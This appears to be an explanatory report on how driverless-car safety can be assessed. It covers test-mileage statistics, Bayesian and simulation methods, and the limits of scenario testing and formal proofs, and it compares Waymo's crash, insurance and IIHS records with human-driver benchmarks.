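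*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) applies the lesson to driverless cars, where substantial confidence in their safety has to come at least partly from evidence other than observed safe driving. Learned software makes that other evidence harder to produce.

### When the rare situations are nearly all different

Developers also drive test miles to find and fix faults. How well this works depends on how many different situations cause failures, as two hypothetical examples show.

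In one hypothetical world, a self-driving car can't handle 100 types of situation, each of which occurs once per million miles. In another, it can't handle 100,000 types, each of which occurs once per billion miles. In both worlds the car meets a situation it can't handle once every 10,000 miles, so a 10-million-mile test produces about 1,000 such encounters.

In the world with 100 types, the testers see each type about ten times and fix them all, so the problem goes away. In the world with 100,000 types, each type has only a 1% chance of turning up. The testers meet about 995 different types, and only a handful appear twice. If they fix every one, 99,005 types remain, and the car meets an unhandled situation every 10,100 miles instead of every 10,000. Halving the rate of unhandled situations would take nearly 700 million miles of testing.

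Both worlds produce the same total number of surprises, but testers can tell them apart by how often the same types recur. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out that the chance that the next surprise is of a new type is roughly the share of surprises so far whose type has appeared only once. That share is about 99% in the world with 100,000 types and practically zero in the other. A developer could calculate it from an ordinary log of failures, though someone would have to decide which failures count as the same type.

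Philip Koopman made much the same comparison in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), his slides for a NASA workshop. He imagined a billion-mile test in which 100,000 types of surprise each occurred once per 100 billion miles. The test would expose 1% of these types, and fixing them would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. Statisticians speak of a heavy tail when very many rare types together make up a large share of all events. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his summary of a position paper, Koopman warns that driving, failing and fixing might not work if the tail is heavy. Cars would then also need a way to recognize when they face a surprise.

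Koopman's slides put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", and the example assumes, perhaps wrongly, that each fix eliminates only one type. If the 100,000 types instead fell into 1,000 families of 100, and a fix for one member eliminated the whole family, each family would appear once on average in the 10-million-mile test. Fixing what the test found would then remove about 63% of the problem instead of 1%.

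Real fixes probably vary between these extremes. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor roadworks. Training it on yellow clothing could help it detect people in both raincoats and work jackets. Other cases depend on context and are harder to generalise. A pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole both involve a person, a pole and a sign, but the two scenes mean different things. Koopman also notes that retraining sometimes fails to correct the behaviour it targets.

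There is also some evidence that most crashes happen in ordinary circumstances. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a study in which more than 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. This counts against testing only strange events. It is weaker evidence against the heavy tail, because a crash on a dry road in daylight may still have involved a rare combination of ordinary things. Koopman counts any such combination as an edge case if the training data contain too few examples of it. Nearly every mistake by a car with working equipment is an edge case by that definition, so it is hard to test the claim that edge cases cause the harm.

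Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that dangerous events are rare and can arise from a vast number of combinations of weather, roads and behaviour, so most driving data contain almost no information about them. They see this, rather than the shape of the tail, as the essential problem. They call it the curse of rarity, and it affects training as well as testing.

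A neural network learns from batches of examples, each of which produces a small correction to its parameters. If only one example in a million concerns danger, a batch of 1,000 will contain none 99.9% of the time. When one does appear, it shifts the average correction sharply. Liu and Feng prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the resulting variance in the corrections is at least a million times greater than it would be if the calculation used only the dangerous examples. They report that existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, while ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to 1.

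A safer car also produces fewer dangerous events to learn from, so progress slows as the car improves. Liu and Feng suggest collecting or generating more rare events, building models that reason better from little data, and making dangerous situations less frequent, for instance by using roadside sensors that detect what the car cannot. Accelerated simulation is an example of the first approach.

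### Which miles count

The rule of three assumes that each mile's outcome is independent of the others and that conditions do not change. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, make a similar assumption and consider it an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. The assumption can still fail badly for hazards that affect the whole fleet at once.

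Suppose a fleet drives 14 million miles in a year in a city where snow falls on five days, and no one is hurt. The fleet has a large sample for most hazards, but for snow its sample is closer to five, because all the cars face the same storms, depend on the same road crews and run the same software. At 95% confidence, five harmless snow days rule out only rates of harm above 45% of snow days. Adding a thousand cars on those same days would hardly lower that limit.

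Software changes are a more regular problem. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate the experience gathered before it. The strictest response would be to restart the mileage count with each release. The RAND fleet of 100 cars covers about 420,000 miles in a week, so with weekly releases it could never show a rate below about 7 events per million miles. Human-driven cars in Waymo's areas are in 3.77 injury crashes of any severity per million miles, so the fleet could never show that its cars match human drivers on this measure, however safe they were or however long they drove.

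If a software update leaves most of the code the same, some of the earlier test miles should still count. Counting all of them would be too generous, because a small change can affect rare behaviour without showing up in ordinary driving.

A new city changes both the exposure and the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo's human benchmark for serious-injury crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. By the rule of three, a system would need 30 million miles without such a crash in Phoenix but fewer than 8 million in San Francisco. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as a known constant and said that this made the test distances they calculated too short. The rate is uncertain because drivers leave many crashes unreported, and it isn't constant, since US deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Koopman adds that companies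 have an incentive to choose the baseline that makes their systems look safest.

Insurers have to price liability in a new city before any claims come in. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, built a pricing model from 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The model estimates each city's crash rate by combining its own record, which received between 12% and 46% of the weight, with the records of the other cities. Pooling the cities predicted crashes much better than treating each one separately, so miles driven in one city do help predict crashes in another. But four cities were too few to show whether weighting them by similarity helps, and Jang estimates that this would take about twelve. The model also covers crashes of all kinds, and the records contain far fewer severe ones.

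### What earlier evidence can add

Besides test-driving a car, engineers analyse its design, test its parts and may have built similar vehicles before. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the driving results. It starts from a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible rates of harm, and updates it with the evidence. When a test produces few or no deaths, the updated estimate depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and hardly anyone can justify an exact shape.

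In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method then uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable conclusion. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, engineers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers. Before road testing, they have confidence *θ* that they have succeeded. They want to claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

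In the worst case consistent with that belief, the car only just meets its target with probability *θ*, and otherwise it is only just worse than a human driver, which makes it the hardest kind of bad car to detect. Let *p* be the human death rate and *ε* the target, a hundredth of *p*. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is good enough are

*θ*/(1 − *θ*) × exp((*p* − *ε*)*n*).

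A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so engineers who start there need no test miles. Engineers who start at 90% have odds of 9 to 1, so the driving has to slightly more than double them, which takes 69 million miles. Starting from even odds takes about 273 million miles, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, and starting at 10% takes 476 million.

The saving therefore comes entirely from the earlier evidence, which must justify 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than people before anyone has proved that it is even as safe. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence might come from a simple backup system, without learned software, that can bring the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This would help with many failures, but a backup's requirements can also have gaps, as with the pedestrian hidden behind parked cars. *Towards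 more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to reduce test driving, likewise concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify fewer miles, although knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes can.

After a single death, the formula in Zhao and colleagues' paper requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, assuming 90% initial confidence, while the classical calculation goes from 275 million to about 435 million. The formula's requirement rises so much because the stated beliefs allow a good car to be almost incapable of killing anyone. In that worst case, a death is very strong evidence that the car is not a good one. An assessor could reduce the increase by stating more about how safe a good car is likely to be, but would need evidence for that too.

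The method can also take earlier driving into account when estimating how many more miles are needed after a software update or a move to a new city. If the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death and engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version needed from scratch because the engineers had 90% confidence that the old version met its ambitious target, but have only a less specific belief that the new one is probably no worse. Even a 1% doubt about an update therefore requires millions of miles of driving, and few test programmes could show that the doubt is 1% rather than 5%.

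The quality of the records also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The monitor can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, but a coarse log may record only that it failed. They found that assessors who tried to use such a log cautiously could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Establishing which kind of failure occurred is also difficult, because after the monitor has braked, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

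Peter Bishop and colleagues have applied conservative Bayesian inference to gradual release, an approach they call confidence bootstrapping. A company that wants to run 50 cars for a month needs confidence about the next few hundred thousand miles, not the next billion. If the cars drive those miles safely, the company has grounds for a somewhat larger fleet. The early claims may be wrong, so the method limits the risk to people until the company has more evidence.

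### What a short test can show

Despite these results, a maker could still show quickly that a car rarely crashes. When the RAND figures appeared, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since driverless cars would still have seat belts and air bags to keep crashes from becoming fatal. About a million miles without a crash would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied there that this held only if the cars drove in the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

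Estimating deaths from crash counts also requires an assumption about how often a crash kills. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, according to RAND's figures. A driverless car with half as many crashes, each twice as likely to be fatal, would kill as many people. That could happen if the software prevented minor bumps in traffic but sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian when the car was moving fast. Serious injuries are a better guide because they are closer to deaths in severity and still common enough to count. Very frequent events, such as test drivers taking over the controls, are a worse guide. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in takeovers useful for planning but not as a basis for safety claims.

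Short tests are also better at exposing a dangerous car than at certifying a safe one. A car ten times as deadly as a human driver has a 95% chance of being in a fatal crash within about 27 million miles, and a car that injures people at ten times the human rate would probably injure someone within the first 400,000. Testers can therefore stop a bad design early, although on a public road someone may be hurt first.

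## What track tests and simulation show

On a test track or in a simulator, developers can stage a dangerous situation instead of waiting for one, and a mistake hurts nobody. Such tests are useful for finding faults but less reliable for predicting how often a vehicle will crash on real roads, because the prediction depends on how well the testers have reproduced the road, the sensors and the people.

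### From a situation to a score

Testers first describe a situation in words, such as another car cutting in ahead. Next they decide which quantities can vary and over what range, and then they pick exact values for each test. Engineers call these three levels of detail functional, logical and concrete scenarios (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*).

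Liu and colleagues used this method in the first half of a driving test that they want independent bodies to give to driverless cars. For the cut-in, they varied only the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds, using values from 11,701 cut-ins recorded in real traffic. For each combination, they calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compared this with how hard human drivers brake when someone cuts in. They dropped the combinations that required almost no braking and those that required harder braking than the human drivers had managed. They divided the rest into a grid, with more cells where the risk was higher, and tested the centre of each cell, which gave 46 test cases.

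Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in 14 simulated scenarios. The car drove each case within a scenario three times and failed the case if it had a collision in any run. One failed case meant a failed scenario, and one failed scenario meant a failed test. Autoware passed six scenarios. It avoided the pedestrian in all 50 cases at a marked crossing, but failed 26 of the 33 cases in which the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. In one of these, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away and the risk was low, but the car braked late and too gently. A developer can use a result like this because it identifies a particular weakness, here in recognising that someone away from a crossing is about to cross.

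Testers also measure coverage, the share of a list or range of situations that their tests have reached. The 14 scenarios correspond to 71.5% of the crashes recorded in the kind of urban driving that Liu and colleagues studied. But those records describe human drivers, and a driverless car may crash in situations that people handle easily. Similarly, testing every cell of the grid covers all its gaps and speeds, but the grid doesn't include wet roads or a lorry blocking the view.

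### What each setting controls

In a simulator, testers control everything, including the weather and the other drivers, and can run thousands of cases in parallel, but the sensors, tyres and road users are all models. On a track, the car and its sensors are real, and testers still choose the layout and direct the other road users. On a public road, the people are real too, but testers can't direct them and may wait a very long time for a rare danger to occur.

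Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 in two of their scenarios on a track in Michigan. A dummy car and a dummy child rode on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five in each scenario. In simulation, the same two scenarios had 57 and 33 cases, and the team describes the track tests as a demonstration. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

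The dummies also moved at a constant speed whatever the Tesla did. This makes a test repeatable, but a real driver might have braked or swerved, and a real child might have frozen or turned back.

### Crash rates from simulated traffic

A set of scenarios can't give a crash rate, because the testers decide how often each danger occurs. To estimate a rate, they need simulated traffic in which dangers are as rare as on real roads, so most of the simulation is uneventful. Importance sampling avoids this by making dangerous events more common and correcting the estimate afterwards.

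Suppose a simulated driver cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, and the tested car crashes in a fifth of those cases. Ordinary simulation then produces one crash per 50,000 encounters. If the testers make the cut-in happen once in ten encounters, they get one crash per 50. They count each as a thousandth of a crash, because the cut-in is a thousand times as common as in ordinary simulation. They still estimate one crash per 50,000 encounters, but they need far less simulation to do it. In general, each run gets the weight *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *P*(*x*) is the probability of that run in ordinary simulated traffic and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the altered traffic.

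In 2023, Feng and colleagues published a version of this method in *Nature* that uses a learning algorithm to decide when to make a simulated driver dangerous. In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) reported that the method speeds up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times, and they built it into a traffic simulator of the same name. They ran about 6,000 episodes with Autoware's planner, which took 936 hours on several cloud servers. They estimated that the planner crashed once every 240 miles (4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile), compared with once every 540,000 miles (1.86 × 10⁻⁶) for an average human driver. The planner's estimated crash rate was therefore about 2,000 times the human rate.

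Liu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with TeraSim's, used the simulator for the second half of their proposed driving test. They estimated that Autoware would have 3,010 crashes per million miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. That was half the earlier ratio, but more because the human benchmark had risen from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles than because Autoware's crash rate had fallen.

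Both estimates concern only part of a driving system. Sun and colleagues gave the planner the exact positions of surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights, so their figure includes no crashes caused by failing to see something. The figure is also weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, since Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as Waymo's system. In addition, the tested car is not at fault in every crash in such a simulation. In a separate TeraSim demonstration, Autoware braked to a stop after another car cut in, then moved off so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it.

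Still, the gap is so large that even an inaccurate estimate is useful. If the simulation had overstated the planner's crash rate a hundredfold, the planner would still crash about 20 times as often as a person, which is a good reason to keep this version off public roads. A planner whose simulated crash rate was close to the human rate would be much harder to judge, because a twofold error in the simulation could make it look safer than people when it was not. Companies are most likely to face this problem when deciding whether to release a car.

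The simulated traffic also exposed faults that a fixed list of scenarios would probably have missed. On a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck when another car edged in, but only if the two cars were in a particular relative position. Liu and colleagues reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

### Simulated people

An importance-sampling estimate is unbiased only relative to the simulated traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the correction leaves that error in the estimate. It also can't account for anything the simulated drivers never do, because those events have zero probability in the simulation.

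Liu and colleagues built their simulated drivers from standard formulas for following a car and changing lanes. They fitted the car-following formula to recordings of real driving, but drivers who obey these formulas never crash. The team therefore gave each simulated driver some chance of briefly ignoring other vehicles, traffic lights or signs. They adjusted these chances to match Michigan crash records from 2016 to 2021. The simulated human crash rate was 2.93 per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. This agreement is weaker evidence of the simulator's realism than it looks, because the team had tuned the simulator to produce it.

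The method also uses human driving to choose which vehicle to make dangerous, by estimating how likely a human-like driver would be to crash in the tested car's place. It therefore concentrates on situations that are dangerous for people and gives less attention to those difficult only for a machine.

Old crash records contain little or nothing about how people behave around driverless cars. Some volunteers in Soni and Fox's experiment stepped in front of the vehicle on purpose, because they knew its passenger could stop it. A model fitted to ordinary traffic would be unlikely to produce that behaviour. Drivers behind a robotaxi may learn to leave more room because it brakes suddenly, or they may lose patience and overtake. Either habit would change the crash rate, but developers can't fit a model to it until drivers have formed it.

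Researchers have paid less attention to the behaviour of simulated road users than to simulated sensors. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Of these, 84 dealt only with perception and 15 only with the behaviour of other road users, though another 21 considered behaviour along with something else.

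### When simulation gets the result wrong

Simulation can give testers false confidence by hiding a failure that would happen in reality, or raise a false alarm by producing one that wouldn't. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) found both problems using a small model car on indoor tracks and a virtual copy of the car and its surroundings. They compared a system that used a neural network to turn camera images directly into driving commands with one that used lidar to locate obstacles and then planned a path around them.

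They also combined real and virtual testing in two ways. In the first, the real car moved around the room, but its software received only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects added.

| Runs that ended in a crash or off the road | Reality | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
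| Camera network, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar and planner, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar and planner, difficult course, exact obstacle positions supplied | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | not tested | not tested |

On an easier course, neither system failed in any setting. On the difficult course, the simulator overpredicted failures for the camera network and underpredicted them for the lidar system, so assuming it was always too harsh or always too lenient would not have corrected its results. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every comparison, which suggests that the sensor data mattered most. The numbers are small, and a split of four failures in eight against none in eight would arise by chance about one time in 13. The experiment shows that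 both kinds of error occur, but not how often they would affect a full-sized car on a street.

In the bottom row, where the system was given exact obstacle positions, simulation and reality agreed, which supports testing a planner this way. But supplying the positions also removed all four real failures. A test like TeraSim's would therefore have recorded no failures on a course where the system failed half the time without those positions.

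The virtual car also turned too tightly, by 45% on left turns and 14% on right turns. The researchers suspect that the model was calibrated on right turns.

Making a simulator's images or physics more realistic may not correct a wrong test result. Of the 235 studies Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 measured more than one of the following: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Even measuring several of these does not show which differences between simulation and reality change a car's test result.

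### Unavoidable crashes and inconsistent cars

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, criticise both main approaches to testing. Driving on public roads covers rare dangers poorly, and many tools that generate dangerous scenarios create situations the tested car couldn't have handled. They cite an analysis of one such tool in which other vehicles caused 151 of 192 crashes. For another method, other vehicles caused all 1,109 crashes.

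Liu and colleagues hold cars to a stricter standard for handling other people's mistakes. Autoware crashed several times on roundabouts because it kept going when it had right of way, even when an aggressive driver was clearly not going to stop. They think it should have been more cautious. This seems right, since passengers are hurt in a crash whoever caused it. But testers learn nothing about the software from a crash that no car could have avoided, so they need to check whether a safe response existed. The braking limit in Liu and colleagues' scenarios is one way to do this.

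Li and colleagues' second, more serious objection is to the assumption that a car that passes a hard case will pass easier ones. Testers usually make this assumption, which lets them concentrate on the hardest cases. Li and colleagues checked it with eight open driving systems at merges, lane changes and intersections. They worked out the smallest gaps in traffic that a car could safely use, then tested smaller and larger ones. Five of the eight systems were inconsistent in at least one situation. All four that relied on end-to-end neural networks sometimes passed a case but failed an easier one. In the situations where this happened, it affected between 1.7% and 7.3% of test cases.

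One of these systems, LMDrive, merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the testers added a second car ten metres behind the first, LMDrive waited, although the second car did not affect whether the gap was safe. This only caused a delay, but it shows how an apparently irrelevant detail can change a decision.

The finding weakens the usual measures of coverage, because testing the centre of a grid cell reveals something about the rest of the cell only if the car behaves consistently across it. Li and colleagues conclude that testing can't currently provide strong enough guarantees, and they want developers to design for consistency from the start. The researchers tested open systems in simulation, so commercial robotaxis may be more consistent.

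### What a proof covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a design meets a requirement in every case that a model allows. It doesn't rely on sampling, so it also covers the cases between test points.

Li and colleagues describe a rule for a car waiting to cross a road on which other traffic has priority. The car may go only if it can reach the crossing point before an approaching vehicle travelling at the speed limit. If the limit is 50 km/h and the vehicle is 70 metres away, it will arrive in about 5 seconds, so a car that needs 4.5 seconds may go. Engineers can prove that a car following this rule always gets there first, whatever the distance, but the proof assumes that the approaching driver keeps to the limit. At 60 km/h, the vehicle arrives in 4.2 seconds and the two may collide, even though the proof is still valid and the software has followed the rule exactly. The proof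 also assumes that the sensors have measured the distance correctly and that the tyres grip as expected.

Leahy and colleagues argue that engineers often verify a model of a complex system instead of the system itself, and that they can't model features of the surroundings that they don't know about. Even a requirement to stop ten feet from any pedestrian involves detecting the pedestrian, deciding to stop and braking. Engineers may be able to verify each step separately, but combining the results is difficult because each step needs a different kind of description.

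A car can also check some of a proof's assumptions while it drives. For example, a monitor might detect that the brakes are slowing the car less than the model predicts. As Leahy and colleagues note, the monitor can't determine whether the car should then brake earlier, stop or drive only in less hazardous conditions. Engineers have to design and verify that response as well.

### Rare scenarios written by AI

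Some researchers now use generative AI to suggest situations that human testers might not think of. *AnchorDrive* (2026) combines a language model with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, to produce dangerous traffic scenarios.

Hodge and colleagues built a system of this kind that runs on a laptop and tested it on a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One language model wrote a layout and another criticised it. The robot then attempted the layout 50 times, and the results guided the next layout. The robot completed the task about 80% of the time in random layouts but did worse in the AI-written ones. One of these, with obstacles crowded around the starting point, led to 144 collisions in 50 attempts.

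The comparison doesn't show that the AI was especially good at finding weaknesses. It usually chose 20 tiles and 10 obstacles, the most the rules allowed, while the random layouts had anywhere from 1 to 20 tiles. Longer tasks in more crowded rooms are harder whichever method generates them. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of tiles and obstacles. The AI also covered a narrower range of possible layouts and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit despite its instructions. Hodge and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to random generation.

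An AI-written scenario can expose a fault, but testers can't use it to estimate a crash rate unless they know how often the situation occurs in reality. They may not know whether it could occur at all. An engineering manager in Belgium, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026), warned that AI-generated scenarios can be unrealistic or unrepresentative of actual driving.

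### Deciding when to stop testing

Song and colleagues interviewed nine people from nine companies in six countries, for about an hour each. The companies included car makers, software firms and a testing business, but the researchers already knew seven of the participants personally or through earlier work with industry, so the sample may not be typical. Participants said companies use simulation for large numbers of cases and for dangerous ones, then add real hardware, tracks and public roads, often returning to simulation when the software changes.

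Moving software into a car can create a gap between testing and use. One engineer said that a model may behave differently after the team has converted and compressed it for the vehicle's computer. Simulations of the original model then test slightly different software from what runs in the car. Another tester described occasional critical failures that the team couldn't reproduce under the same conditions, which makes it hard to confirm that a repair has worked.

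The researchers grouped these and other difficulties into 13 challenges, and concluded that the most fundamental was deciding whether the evidence was sufficient. Participants had ways to collect more scenarios and make simulations more realistic, but no generally effective way to decide when they had tested enough. They used coverage figures, mileage targets and certification results, and some relied partly on experience when these were inconclusive. One participant organised the evidence into a safety case but still found it hard to define "safe enough". Two others said that shortages of time and equipment could restrict coverage or force a team to accept known limitations.

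## What crash records of driverless fleets show

A crash record includes the harm a fleet does on open roads, whether or not anyone foresaw the circumstances. Waymo's record is the best evidence against the strong claim that controlled testing reveals little about safety in open environments. Over 271.3 million driverless miles in five US areas, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It also reports 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

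These percentages imply about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and about 183 injury crashes where they would have had 1,024. Although three is a small count, chance alone could hardly explain the difference from 58. Allowing for random variation, the true reduction in serious-injury crashes is probably between 85% and 99%. The count could still rise a little, because Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and some reports arrive late. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction to about 90%.

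Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across familiar and unfamiliar conditions, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Situations that nobody had tested therefore caused at most 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of the human rate. The record doesn't show what share of Waymo's injury crashes came from such situations. The low rate also can't be credited to controlled tests alone, because Waymo drove on public roads with people at the wheel before it removed them.

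### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates a human crash rate for comparison from police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties it serves. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways. Its researchers described the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million miles.

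Crash rates also vary within a city, so Waymo weights the benchmark by where its own cars drive. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles in the suburbs and five downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 1.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 3.8, the rate human drivers would have if they drove where the fleet does.

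About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo raises its human benchmark to include them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that collides with someone's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver. Comparing its rate with one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous.

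Waymo's comparison with human drivers doesn't account for every difference. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. None of its cities in the comparison gets much snow. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it the right comparison for estimating how robotaxis change safety on today's streets, but it doesn't show how they compare with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

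### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. It uses crash reports that companies have had to file with the federal government since 2021. Until June 2025, the rules covered any physical contact, so the files include incidents that few human drivers would report, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park.

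The researchers began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents away from public roads, those in which a person was driving, those that weren't really crashes and two without a usable description, which left 736. They read the company's account of each and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes and counted both answers. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these crashes, 64 of them with no human driver.

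Over about 50 million miles, driverless vehicles were in 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. Crashes that injured someone were reduced by 81%.

The results by city, which also appear in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), differ considerably from Waymo's:

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo: human benchmark | Waymo: reduction in injury crashes | IIHS: difference in police-reportable crashes |
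|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% higher |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | not studied |

The Austin result in the last column is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. We can learn almost nothing about Waymo's safety in Austin from a sample that small.

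San Francisco is more informative. Waymo's injury rate there is close to its rate elsewhere, so its 90% reduction depends heavily on the high human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury rate at only 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of the benchmark Waymo used. They did not correct for unreported crashes, and they used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mostly in San Francisco itself. Their comparison therefore probably understates the improvement in the city. The direction of the difference is more certain than its size, because Waymo's cars had 47% fewer injury crashes even when Waymo's own injury count is set against the IIHS human rate.

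The study's analysis is independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports, which were often vague or partly redacted. The researchers found some evidence that they had classified the crashes sensibly. The federal files record police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers judged reportable, but in only 16% of those they judged not reportable.

### Insurance claims

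Liability claims against Waymo offer a check that doesn't depend on police records or anyone's reading of a crash report. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), in *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?*, counted these claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo. According to Jang, there were nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. Those percentages imply that human drivers would have faced about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance.

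Newer cars have better safety equipment, which might explain part of the difference. The researchers therefore also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were still 86% and 90%.

Liability claims are a better guide than crash counts to the harm Waymo might be responsible for, because a driver who runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi will rarely have a good claim against its owner. For the same reason, claims are less reliable than crash counts as a measure of all the harm that occurs around the cars.

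### What the averages conceal

Waymo's reductions vary widely by type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, following another collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
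| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes account for about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected from human drivers. In most of Waymo's front-to-rear crashes, another vehicle hit the robotaxi. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that in the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as the reverse.

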